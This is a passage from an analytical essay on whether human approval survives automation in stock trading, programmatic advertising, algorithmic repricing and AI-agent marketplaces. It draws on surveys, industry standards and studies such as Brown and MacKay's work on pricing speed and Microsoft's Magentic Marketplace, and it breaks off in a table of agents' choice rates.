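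This appears to follow the claim's four steps: software speeds up trading, waiting for a person starts to lose trades, orders move to venues without that delay, and the older exchange gives up its human checkpoint to keep its remaining orders. Having people on the floor can't have been the NYSE's only disadvantage, though, because Nasdaq, which had no floor and was already fully electronic, lost market share to the same new venues at a similar rate. Electronic trading was also cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, early in the changeover, so even investors in no hurry had reason to prefer it. Speed made it impossible for a person to approve the market maker's posted prices, but lower cost may have mattered as much as speed in replacing the investor's broker on the floor.

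### What people still decide

Some floor work survived because it doesn't depend on speed. An opening or closing auction collects orders and executes them together at one price, so a broker has time to think. Floor brokers were handling about a third of the NYSE's order flow when it temporarily closed its floor during the pandemic in 2020, Markets Media reported. Michael Blaugrund of the NYSE said that during the closure no human market maker could step in if the software failed to open a stock. *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, a podcast from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, describes people as important at the open and close and for new listings, and trading in between as mostly electronic.

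In the fast part of the market, software makes the trades, while people choose the strategy, decide how much the firm may lose, supervise the trading and step in when something looks wrong. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body that trading firms run, describes the usual controls. Before an order reaches the market, separate software checks it against a permitted price range, a maximum order size and a limit on the firm's total position. Because this software is outside the trading model, a bad prediction can't override the checks. The review recommends that each trading model have one named person responsible for its code and another for how the business uses it.

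These supervisors are on the loop and can't undo a completed trade, so protection depends mostly on the limits. The limits have to be set correctly before trading starts, because a faulty program can repeat a small error thousands of times before anyone reacts, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

### How far does the case generalize?

Three features of stock trading leave almost no room for approving individual trades.

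The first order to arrive takes the whole prize, so w₁, the chance of winning with review in the break-even condition, falls to about zero. For the bracket supplier it fell only to 12%, and review paid again once mistakes became expensive enough. When w₁ is about zero, review doesn't pay however expensive mistakes become. The firm trades without review if that makes money and otherwise stays out of the market.

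One share of a company is also as good as another, so a buyer has no reason to wait for a preferred seller. A buyer of steel brackets, by contrast, may well care who makes them and whether they will arrive on time.

Mistakes are also small compared with the cost of catching them. Ten seconds after a FTSE 100 race, the winner had lost more than £23 in only about one case in a hundred. The average gain was £2, so a reviewer who cost $2 a trade would use up most of the profit even if the exchange agreed to wait. Reviewers would also have about 71,000 races a day to read. All three pressures (counterparty speed, volume and cheaper rivals) therefore work against human approval here, and removing the speed pressure alone would not bring the reviewer back.

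The first of these features, priority for earlier orders, is a rule that exchanges chose. Aquilina and colleagues trace it back to human trading, when people judged which order came first much less precisely than computers do. Exchanges could change the rule, for example by processing orders in batches, and some already slow orders down. A company buying brackets would have to make a special effort to adopt such a rule. Even within finance, investors still negotiate many large trades privately. The markets that most resemble stock exchanges are those where a standard item goes automatically to whoever responds first. A firm can usually find out whether it is in such a market by asking how its customers choose.

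### Do trading firms let AI agents trade?

AI in the broad sense already helps to set prices on exchanges. XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026) describes a trading firm that trains price-prediction models on tens of thousands of specialized chips. These models do one narrow job inside a trading system. An AI agent built on a language model could read the news, form a plan and place orders, but professional firms mostly keep such agents away from the market.

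FMSB found in February 2026 that firms were not using generative AI, which includes language models, directly in trading. One reason is that it is too slow. In the review's example of a currency-trading system, a language model turns news and central bank reports into a signal, but because of its latency the designers keep it several steps away from any client or exchange. In this market, faster software makes the final decision instead of the language model, just as it replaced the specialist.

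Later evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey, covered in Jakubowski's (2026) *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, found that autonomous trading and execution remained limited. Lyudvig's (2026) *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* reported in November that nearly half of the firms in another survey regularly used generative AI. In October, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, some investment teams at the hedge fund Citadel had built AI versions of themselves to do research, but the firm encouraged its stock-pickers to use AI to challenge their ideas rather than to produce them.

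Traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. They have jobs to protect, but a market maker's tests give their view some support. For *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, Optiver gave language models its intern exam and a simulation for traders with six months' experience. The models roughly matched the interns on many questions. In the simulation, they often adjusted a price correctly to new information and traded on it, but then failed to adjust again when more arrived. Newer models did better, so this weakness may not last.

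Some ordinary investors have gone further than professionals in handing trading decisions to software. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* groups the AI agent products retail brokers had launched by June 2026 according to whether the agent can only view an account, needs the customer to approve each order, or can trade by itself. Robinhood, a US broker, lets an agent trade with a set amount of money in a separate account without anyone approving each transaction. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July and were mostly using them to experiment.

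Robinhood's customers have given up approval of individual trades, although speed did not require it. They are not competing over differences of ten microseconds, and an agent that takes several seconds to reach a decision would be too slow to do so. The firms with the fastest counterparties have kept the same kind of agent mostly in research.

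## Why does nobody approve individual online advertising purchases?

Software buys a large part of online advertising one reader at a time, in a fraction of a second. An advertising exchange takes bids until a deadline and then sells to the highest bidder. Unlike a stock exchange, it gives no priority to the fastest. Advertisers have still given up approving individual purchases as completely as traders have, so something other than a race to bid first must explain why they did.

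### One auction, step by step

The industry calls one showing of an advertisement to one person an impression. Real-time bidding is an auction for a single impression. On Google's exchange, as Google's *Real-time Bidding* guide for bidders describes it, an auction runs roughly like this:

1. A person opens a page or app with space for an advertisement.
2. The exchange sends a bid request, which describes the impression, to programs that bid on behalf of advertisers.
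3. Each program works out what the impression is worth to its clients and replies with a bid and an advertisement, or declines.
4. The exchange closes the auction and picks the highest bid.
5. The winning advertisement appears on the page.

Smaato's *OpenRTB 2.5 Specifications*, another exchange's documentation, lists what a bid request can contain: details of the app, the device and the person using it, the pricing rule, and the time limit. Under a first-price rule, the winner pays what it bid. Under a second-price rule, a winner that bid $5 per thousand impressions against a rival's $4 pays about $4.

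Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a bidder's reply, depending on the format and the type of auction, and ignores later replies. People often give the limit as a tenth of a second, which is near the bottom of that range. To qualify for the impressions that a given location handles, a bidder should miss the deadline on at most 2% of requests, according to Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application*.

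Within the auction's time limit, a bid that arrives after 20 milliseconds has no advantage over one that arrives after 70. The auction works like the patient bracket buyer, who collected quotes until evening and then compared them, but it closes in well under a second. An advertiser that sent each bid to a manager for approval would miss every deadline, however slow its rivals were. The deadline is short because the reader will have finished the article or left before a manager could answer.

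### Would more time help?

Even with a longer deadline, a manager could not approve each purchase, because there are too many. The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) from the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, uses purchase records from some of its members. It reports that 66 advertisers bought 20.9 billion impressions for $160 million in the first quarter of 2026. That is 232 million impressions a day, or about 3.5 million for each advertiser. A reviewer who spent three seconds on each would get through 9,600 in an eight-hour day, so the average advertiser would need about 370 reviewers working every day, including weekends, to check just the auctions it won.

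Those 66 companies are a tiny part of the market. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025 puts the worldwide market at $123 billion a year. At the same average price, that would buy roughly 44 billion impressions a day. The number of auctions is probably higher, because some end without a sale.

The low price of an impression is as much of an obstacle. The 66 advertisers paid an average of 0.77 cents per impression. At the $40 an hour assumed for the bracket supplier's reviewer, three seconds of reading costs 3.3 cents. If one impression in five were worthless, a reviewer who spotted every one would save the advertiser 0.15 cents per impression. Review would cost more than 20 times what it saved, even if the exchange set no time limit. The calculation changes if an advertisement appears beside something offensive enough to damage the advertiser's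 reputation, but checking sites guards against that more cheaply than checking impressions.

### Did fast sellers force buyers to automate?

In the 1990s, companies bought space on websites much as they bought it in magazines. The advertiser and the publisher agreed on an insertion order, a contract specifying which advertisements would run, where, for how long and at what price, often signed by fax. People approved every purchase, but one purchase might cover a month of advertising. As websites multiplied, ad networks began selling space from many sites in bulk, often without telling the advertiser exactly where its advertisements would run. Exchanges started auctioning space in the mid-2000s, and Google's exchange adopted real-time bidding in 2009. Many advertisers had therefore stopped knowing exactly where each advertisement ran before the auctions became fast.

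The deadline is short largely because of what buyers wanted. A publisher can take weeks to sell next month's space on its sports page, but it doesn't know who will open that page. An advertiser that wants to pay only for people who looked at running shoes yesterday has to decide after such a person arrives. The ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) lists precise targeting and savings from automation as the attractions of buying through software. The ANA said in the study's preliminary report that buyers' main incentive was cost, meaning the most impressions for every dollar.

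Both statements describe buyers in 2023, long after the change, so they are weak evidence of why companies switched. But they fit the history better than the idea that sellers sped up and buyers had to follow. An advertiser can also avoid the exchanges, since people still negotiate some campaigns directly with publishers. If it does, pressure will probably come from rivals that reach the same readers for less money.

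### Where human judgment went

People now set the terms on which the software buys. They choose a budget, a maximum bid, and the kind of person they want to reach. They can also use a blocklist to exclude particular sites, or an approved-site list to limit the advertisements to the sites it names. Buyers on Google's exchange can also filter the bid requests they receive, which Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* calls pretargeting. After the campaign, reports show where the money was spent.

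Blocklists are easier to start with but much weaker, because new sites aren't on them yet. General Motors used them and still found its advertisements on questionable sites. In 2018, according to the ANA study, the company discovered that its advertisements had run on more than 800,000 web properties, although 28,000 of these accounted for 99% of the impressions. It tested approved lists of 15,000 and 4,000 sites, and neither reduced performance. A year earlier, JPMorgan Chase had cut the number of sites it advertised on from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, also without worse results and with little change in price.

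At three minutes a site, one person could inspect 5,000 sites in 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks. The ANA suggests choosing 75 to 100 trusted sellers, each with many sites, which would take even less time. It also sees a case for spending 5% of the budget outside the list to discover new sites. Human approval is therefore practical in online advertising if the person approves sellers instead of impressions. A seller that has to wait a week for approval can sell its ad space to other buyers in the meantime.

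Many companies did not do this work, or even read the reports. In the ANA's survey of its members in autumn 2023, only 46% said their company tracked how many websites a typical campaign used. One explanation, which Bill Duggan of the ANA gave in AdExchanger's *The ANA Releases Its Second Transparency Report*, is that marketers are embarrassed to ask specialists questions that might make them look stupid.

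### What the controls missed

The ANA's 2023 study matched records from advertisers' buying platforms with records from ad verification firms. It covered $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. Sixty-seven companies wanted to take part, but only 21 could, because legal and other obstacles kept the rest from getting their own data.

The advertisers in the study each bought ads on an average of 44,000 websites and apps, with individual totals from 3,627 to 222,534. Yet 3,000 sites supplied 86% of the impressions. In a subset of the data, the rate of fraudulent traffic, such as visits by bots, was twice as high on the less-used sites as on the 500 largest.

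Of each dollar that advertisers put into a buying platform, 36 cents paid for impressions that met the study's quality tests, and 29 cents went to intermediaries' fees. The other 35 cents bought impressions that were fraudulent, that nobody could see, that the verification firms could not measure, or that ran on "made for advertising" sites. These sites use paid clickbait to draw visitors to cheaply made articles packed with advertisements. They received 15% of the spending and supplied 21% of the impressions. Every advertiser bought some impressions on these sites, and one spent 42% of its money on them.

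Bidding software bought from these sites because they did well on the measures it used. Their impressions were 25% cheaper than others, usually counted as visible, and involved little detectable fraud. But the research firm Jounce Media, which the ANA study cites, estimated that their advertisements were at least 50% less likely than average to be credited with a sale. Because the software was optimizing for the wrong thing, a person would have had to notice the problem.

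A person might have missed it too. Jounce found that many of these sites removed their advertisements for visitors who typed in the address, and filled the page with them for those who came through social media, search engines or recommendation links. A manager who checked one of these sites by typing in its address would have seen a cleaner page than the advertiser's customers did. Names could also mislead. One such site mentioned in the study, the AI-generated *Herald Weekly*, sounds much like a respectable newspaper.

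The ANA has repeated the measurement regularly since 2024. The table gives its 2023 results and three later ones. A qualifying impression is one that passed all the quality tests.

| Period | Advertisers | Spending on qualifying impressions | Spending on made-for-advertising sites | Sites and apps per advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022–Jan 2023 | 21 | 36% | 15% | 44,000 (average) |
| Nov 2024–Mar 2025 | 23 | 41% | 0.4% | 53,799 (median) |
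| July–Sept 2025 | 21 | 39% | 0.5% | 26,372 (median) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 66 | 43.3% | 1.1% | 32,998 (better half); 67,049 (worse half) |

The ANA (2026) reported that the share of spending on qualifying impressions reached a record 45.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The later figures include streaming television, which is harder to measure. Without streaming, the share was already 47.1% in the third quarter of 2025.

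These advertisers nearly stopped paying for made-for-advertising sites without having to approve individual impressions. The ANA had publicized the problem with its first results in June 2023, trade bodies had then agreed on a definition of such sites, and vendors had begun to sell tools for blocking them. The share of companies in the ANA's survey that tracked their spending on these sites rose from 8% before those results came out to 21% by that autumn. Checking purchases afterwards worked here, at least for companies that look at the results.

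The ANA's participants may be unusually careful, since they volunteered for an audit. Pixalate (2025) estimated that 10% of open programmatic spending on the web worldwide, about $716 million, still went to made-for-advertising sites in the second quarter of 2025. Pixalate sells fraud protection and makes its own list of such sites, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the ANA's. The ANA (2025) reported that its participants spent a median of 0.8% on these sites that quarter, but that some spent as much as 28.7%. Not every blocking tool worked as promised. The advertising agency group GroupM announced new protections in 2023, but Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* shows a Ford advertisement that GroupM had placed on a site meeting the ANA's definition of made-for-advertising.

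The number of sites an advertiser used was a poor guide to waste. Early in 2025, the median advertiser used more sites than the 2023 average, but almost no money went to made-for-advertising ones. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) for that quarter found that the top 3,000 sites and apps supplied 90.3% of impressions, so the thousands of others added little to the total.

The ANA also argues that careful buying costs less. It ranks advertisers by the share of their money that reaches qualifying impressions. In the first quarter of 2026, the top half paid $5.45 per thousand impressions and the bottom half paid $7.40. In the next quarter, the top half paid more, $7.90 against $6.55. It still paid less per thousand qualifying impressions, $11.94 against $13.80, but some of that gap is an automatic result of how the ANA ranks advertisers.

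It is also unclear how much of the remaining spending counted as waste was actually wasted. In the second quarter of 2026, the worse half of advertisers spent 22.7% of their money on impressions that nobody could measure, some of which may have been good. In a separate analysis of streaming television, the ANA (2026) found that measured visibility on identical supply could range from 0 to 100%, depending on the measuring equipment. An advertiser can use that kind of audit to decide where to investigate, but not to determine whether viewers saw the advertisement.

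### Agents that buy whole campaigns

AI agents are starting to do the work that people had kept, such as choosing publishers and agreeing on terms. In October 2025, PubMatic, Scope3 and other advertising technology companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), a common format for messages between a buyer's agent and a seller's. Marketing Brew's *Ad-tech companies are looking to standardize agentic AI media buying* (2025) explains that the protocol lets the two agents make a deal without an auction for each impression. The project's documentation, Ad Context Protocol (2026), lists tools that let an agent find ad space, create a purchase, supply the advertisements and track their delivery.

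When an agent buys space for next month, both sides of the deal can be software, but no reader is waiting for a page to load, so a manager can usually look at the plan first. Early versions of these systems keep that step. MediaPost's *Supply-Side Consortium Unveils Agentic Ad Protocol, Invites Ad Industry To Join* reports that the developers demonstrated a live purchase at the protocol's launch and that a person had to approve it. AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand* reports that agents cannot book large campaigns without human approval and that, for now, people must also approve the advertisements themselves. Agile Brand Guide's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)* describes coordinating software that makes sure "a human approves what matters", a phrase that leaves open which decisions need approval.

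The IAB Tech Lab, the industry body behind the OpenRTB format for bid requests, has its own standards, the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). They got that name in February 2026 and include kits for building buyer and seller agents, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab names its agentic ad initiative AAMP*. Version 2.3, which The Desk (2026) covered in July, requires human approval for spending outside value-based limits. Any step that commits money must follow fixed rules that give the same result every time, so an agent can't improvise a price. Companies can also require a privacy review before going ahead.

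Another Tech Lab standard, the Agentic RTB (real-time bidding) Framework, puts AI agents inside the auctions. IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?* gives the time for bidding as 200 to 500 milliseconds, which is too short for a platform to consult several agents on other companies' servers. The framework therefore runs the agents inside the platform itself. The time is also too short for a person to approve each bid.

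Companies could still drop the remaining human approvals to save money. Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab accelerates push to make agentic AI more practical* describes repeated staff cuts as background to the new standards, and a company with fewer campaign managers has a motive to raise the price above which a purchase needs their approval.

Value limits also miss losses made up of many small payments. Advertisers lost money to made-for-advertising sites in payments of less than a cent each, so no limit on the size of a single purchase would have stopped those payments. If an agent asks a manager to approve a $200,000 campaign, the manager can prevent this kind of loss only by seeing which sellers will get the money, in a list short enough to read.

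## What happens when online sellers let software set their prices?

Online sellers rarely have customers who need an answer in seconds, since a shopper may take a week to choose a kettle. The pressure to act quickly comes from rival sellers, whose software can change a price while the shopper is still reading reviews, and from marketplaces, whose software determines which seller's offer the shopper sees first. Online retail therefore tests a looser version of the claim, in which fast competitors, rather than fast customers, push people out of pricing decisions.

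### How a repricer works

A repricer is a program that changes a seller's prices automatically. It checks what rivals charge for the same product, applies a rule such as "one cent less than the cheapest", and posts the new price. The seller can set a minimum and a maximum price. Small sellers on Amazon can subscribe to a repricer, as Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) explain in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*. Amazon sends the software frequent updates on the 20 lowest prices for a product. According to Amazon's documentation in 2015, a seller could change prices every 20 minutes.

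When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon's software picks one for the featured offer, or Buy Box, the panel with the button that puts the product in the shopper's cart. The other sellers appear on a separate page. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that 82% of Amazon's sales went through the Buy Box.

Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle at $25. One uses repricing software that undercuts the cheapest rival by a cent, down to a floor of $20. The other checks prices by hand every morning and cuts the kettle to $24.50 at 9:00. If the software can act every 20 minutes, it posts $24.49 by 9:20, so the hand-priced kettle is cheapest for at most 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes. A cut to $22 the next morning gains at most another 20 minutes. Only a price below $20 would stay the lowest, and the seller doesn't know the rival's floor.

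If the second seller also gets a repricer, the two programs undercut each other by about six cents an hour and reach $20 in roughly three days. After that, the seller who set the lower floor has the lower price. Neither seller approves individual prices any more, but the outcome still depends on how little profit each decided to accept.

### How much do hand-priced sellers lose?

Chen and colleagues checked the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes for about four months in 2014 and 2015. They classed a seller as algorithmic if its price for a product closely followed a target, such as the lowest rival price, and changed at least 20 times. They found 543 such sellers, 2.4% of the total.

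These sellers seemed to do well. They typically kept offering a product for 30 days, compared with 15 for other sellers, and had far more customer feedback, which suggests that they sold more. They also won the Buy Box more often than other sellers at the same position in Amazon's list, except at the very top. But successful sellers may simply be more likely to buy repricing software, so these figures don't show how much the software helped. The method also misses sellers whose software rarely changed prices.

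A low price was the best predictor of winning the Buy Box, but when there were several sellers, the cheapest won only 50–60% of the time. Customer feedback also mattered. A seller with good feedback who set prices by hand could therefore charge a little more and still win, so the kettle seller's 20 minutes a day is close to the worst case. Still, Chen and colleagues thought the competition might end with "all serious sellers adopting automation".

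Their figures suggest that the volume of price changes would be a large part of the reason. For half of the products in the second round of data collection, the Buy Box price changed more than 14 times in six weeks. That is about one change every three days, which a person could easily follow for a single product. A seller with 1,000 such products would face about 330 changes a day. At three minutes each, handling them would take nearly 17 hours.

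### The $23 million book

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book that cost $35.54 used. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recounts how he worked out why by checking the page repeatedly. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

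Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed to charge more than profnath did. Together, the rules raised bordeebook's price by about 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268), so it doubled about every three days. If the product had been less than one, the price would have fallen towards zero.

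The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. A price rising 27% a day takes about 51 days to get from $134.97 to the peak, so it's possible that nobody had looked for seven weeks. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation Is Impacting E-Commerce* concludes that neither program had price limits. Starting from $134.97, a ceiling of $500 would have stopped the climb on the sixth day. A person who checked once a week would have seen a price of about $700 at worst, and would probably have known that something was wrong.

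Hardly anyone would pay $23 million for a book about flies, so the mistake cost the sellers at most the chance to sell a copy at a normal price.

### Stock sold for a penny

Sellers have much less time to catch a price that is too low than one that is too high, because shoppers buy the underpriced goods. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, the repricing software RepricerExpress cut prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that one video game retailer, Go2Games, shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. Another seller said that $15,000 of stock sold within 40 minutes, according to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014). Amazon said it had canceled the vast majority of the orders but couldn't cancel those that sellers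 had already dispatched.

Fortune attributes the failure to a loop in which the software kept lowering prices, the reverse of the book spiral. Channel 4 News reported at the time that the cause was unclear, though RepricerExpress accepted that its software was at fault. A sensible minimum price would stop a loop, but if the fault is in the program that applies the minimum, the seller needs a separate check. Trading firms keep their order limits outside the software that decides what to trade for this reason.

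A weekly check would not have helped, because the damage was done within an evening. But the seller could have required human approval just for large cuts, such as those of more than 30%. Ordinary one-cent reductions would still have gone out at once, and a £40 game could not have fallen to a penny while the seller was away. At worst, the seller would have missed some sales during a real price war.

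### Slow shops that stay in business

Amazon's featured offer goes to one seller at a time, but slow pricing has proved easier to sustain when shoppers choose among separate websites. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded hourly prices for allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They did not reveal which retailer was which, but found that two could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day, before dawn, and two changed them only once a week, early on Sunday morning.

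For identical products, the retailer that updated prices daily charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days. This suggests their software was following the slower retailer's prices.

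A person could also have reacted within three days, but not to every price change. Brown and MacKay's figures imply that the fastest retailer made about 236 price changes a day to allergy medicines alone, which would take almost 12 hours to approve at three minutes each. The retailers that updated weekly each made about six or seven changes a week, which a manager could approve in under half an hour. The data don't show whether managers approved them, but large retailers can evidently leave a week for approval and still have customers while rivals update their prices every hour.

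### Why a slow shop might earn more

Brown and MacKay offer an explanation of how slow shops can prosper. In their simplest example, two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. A shop's sales are

q = 1 − p + r

where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A shop that charges more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 1, sells 1 unit and earns 1.

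If one shop can change its price instantly, its most profitable price is (1 + s)/2, where s is the slow shop's price. When the slow shop cuts its price by 10 cents, the fast one cuts by 5 cents, so the slow shop gains only half the customers it would have won from a rival that did nothing. This makes discounts less worthwhile, so the slow shop charges 1.50 instead of 1. The fast shop then charges 1.25.

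| Speed of the fast shop | Slow shop's price | Slow shop's sales | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's price | Fast shop's sales | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the slow shop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice as fast | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Instant | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

When its rival reprices instantly, the slow shop sells a quarter less than under ordinary competition but earns about an eighth more, because its customers pay higher prices. It earns less than the fast shop, but if it became equally fast, both shops' prices would return to 1 and it would lose that gain. In this model, then, slow firms don't have to copy fast ones or shrink into irrelevance, so the last step of the argument for abandoning human approval fails.

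Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026) describes the same effect from a challenger's point of view. A small grocer could once attract shoppers by cutting the price of milk, and might keep some of them even if the big supermarket matched the cut a day or two later. The grocer loses that opportunity when a rival matches the cut immediately.

The slow shop has another reason to automate. If both shops use programs that set prices by fixed rules based on each other's prices, competition can weaken further. For example, if each program charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price, both prices settle at 1.50 and each shop earns 1.50. Neither shop can do better by changing its rule alone. A slow shop might give up human pricing in the hope of higher prices, even if it doesn't regret any sales it has lost.

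The result also depends on customers having some loyalty, because the break-even condition requires the chance of a sale to stay fairly high despite the delay. If two sellers offer the same kettle on Amazon and the cheaper one gets the featured offer, the slow seller can't charge 20% more and keep three quarters of its sales.

### Does speed explain the price gap?

Brown and MacKay also fitted a version of their model to the five retailers. They estimated that differences in pricing speed raised average prices by 5.2% and total profits by 9.6%, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously. Every retailer's profits rose, by 22% for the fastest and by 4.5% and 3.8% for the two that updated prices weekly. The second-fastest lost about an eighth of its market share but earned 6.4% more.

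These gains come from a model that assumes the mechanism, uses Google searches as a proxy for market shares, and gives every retailer the same costs. In that model, speed explains little of the weekly retailers' high prices. The model predicts that even if all five retailers had set prices simultaneously, the two weekly ones would have charged 32% and 36% more than the fastest, because their customers are less likely to go elsewhere. The observed link between slow pricing and high prices is therefore weak evidence that one causes the other.

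Evidence from gas stations is mixed on whether unequal pricing speed raises prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that German stations changed prices more often and charged more after adopting pricing software. But Brown and MacKay note that, where two stations competed, an earlier version of the study found higher prices only if both had adopted it. This result fits collusion, or programs responding to each other, better than one fast station facing a slow one. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the effect of unequal speed. They found that prices rose because a legal settlement left one fuel retailer unable to track rivals' prices as quickly as its competitors could.

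### When the fast firm sets the terms

Companies that sell repricers advertise speed as a way to beat rivals. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) describes one company whose basic plan changes prices every hour and whose premium plan responds to a rival within 90 seconds. In this newer paper, the fast firm not only reacts well to its rival's price but also commits to a rule that punishes the rival for charging too little.

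Their example uses a different demand formula, under which ordinary competition leads each firm to charge 1.00 and earn a profit of 0.75. The fast firm wants its rival to charge 2.15. If the rival does, the fast firm charges 1.93. If the rival charges anything else, the fast firm's program immediately switches to the firm's most profitable response, which usually means undercutting the rival.

If the rival refuses to charge 2.15, the best it can do is charge 1.14. The program then responds with 1.05, and the rival earns 0.76. It would earn the same by charging 2.15, so it gains nothing by refusing. When it does charge 2.15, the fast firm's profit rises to 1.21. Brown and MacKay call this coercion, and it can leave customers worse off than a cartel would. If the two firms had colluded to maximize their joint profit, each would have charged 2.00 and earned 1.00.

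The slow firm's sales fall by more than half, from 0.75 units to 0.35, yet its profit is slightly higher than under ordinary competition. It gained more in the earlier model, but here the fast firm takes nearly all of the benefit. Losing that many sales could also hurt a real seller in ways the model omits. The seller might lose bulk discounts from suppliers, and on Amazon it would collect less of the customer feedback that helps to win the Buy Box.

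The slow firm's price can rise above the competitive level even if the firm doesn't know it faces an algorithm. In a simulation with a simpler rule, the firm kept moving its price in whichever direction had last increased its profit. After about 20 rounds, the price had settled well above the competitive level. A manager approving each increase would have had good evidence for it, since profits did rise. Human approval can stop a firm from selling games for a penny, but it would not have prevented these increases.

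All of this is theory. In WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026), Alexander MacKay said that the research did not look at which companies use the practice. For the effect to occur, a rival must also be able to observe or learn the rule. The effect weakens as the number of competitors grows, though in the paper's example prices are still 18% above the competitive level with ten slower rivals.

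### What marketplaces and courts allow

Amazon lets sellers use both its own repricing tools and other companies'. A marketplace can also decide how often sellers may change their prices, and so control who has a speed advantage. Brown and MacKay calculate that a marketplace that gave shoppers' interests at least as much weight as sellers' profits would give no seller such an advantage. A marketplace that sells its own products has an incentive to keep the fastest pricing for itself. In its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission said the company had estimated that it could detect price changes on thousands of popular products almost anywhere online within hours. The commission also alleged that Amazon responded to those changes automatically.

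American competition law is better suited to firms that agree on prices than to one firm that is faster than its rivals. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) lists recent cases that include litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and *Gibson v. Cendyn*, about hotels that used the same pricing software. A federal appeals court ruled for the defendants in *Gibson* in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. Both disputes involve competitors that share a software supplier. Coercion requires neither shared software nor an agreement, so a ruling for the plaintiffs would not necessarily have applied to it.

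Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, wants courts to stop assuming that firms are unlikely to coordinate without an explicit agreement. The Cato Institute (2026) argues the opposite, that firms have to track competitors' prices to compete and that algorithms just make this cheaper. Both could be right about different programs, since a rule that matches a rival's price cuts can also discourage the rival from making them.

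MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that competition law can't solve a problem that arises without collusion, and propose regulating when and how firms set prices. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* discusses one option, which is to let firms change prices only once a week. Managers at every retailer would then have time to approve prices, but no retailer could respond to a sudden shortage until the following week, and all of them might charge more to cover that risk.

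## Do AI agents favor whoever answers first?

In online retail, software set the prices but people still did most of the buying. If an AI agent does the buying too, a seller that keeps human approval could lose sales if that agent takes the first acceptable offer instead of waiting to compare several, as the patient bracket buyer does. Researchers have begun to test how AI agents choose, mostly in simulated markets.

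### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which AI agents do the buying and the selling. In the larger of its two versions, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. Customers want either a Mexican meal or a home-improvement contractor. One customer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages some of the restaurants, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

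A purchase succeeds only if it meets every requirement. The customer's benefit is then the order's value, which the researchers set at twice its average price, minus the price paid. An order that usually costs $16 is worth $32, so a customer who pays $14 for it gains $18. If the restaurant lacks the required outdoor seating, the customer loses the $14. Time doesn't enter the calculation, so waiting for a second proposal would not have reduced the customer's benefit.

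In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* study, agents chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues summarize this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly. Microsoft's post about the study gives figures for individual models.

| Model behind the customer's agent | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
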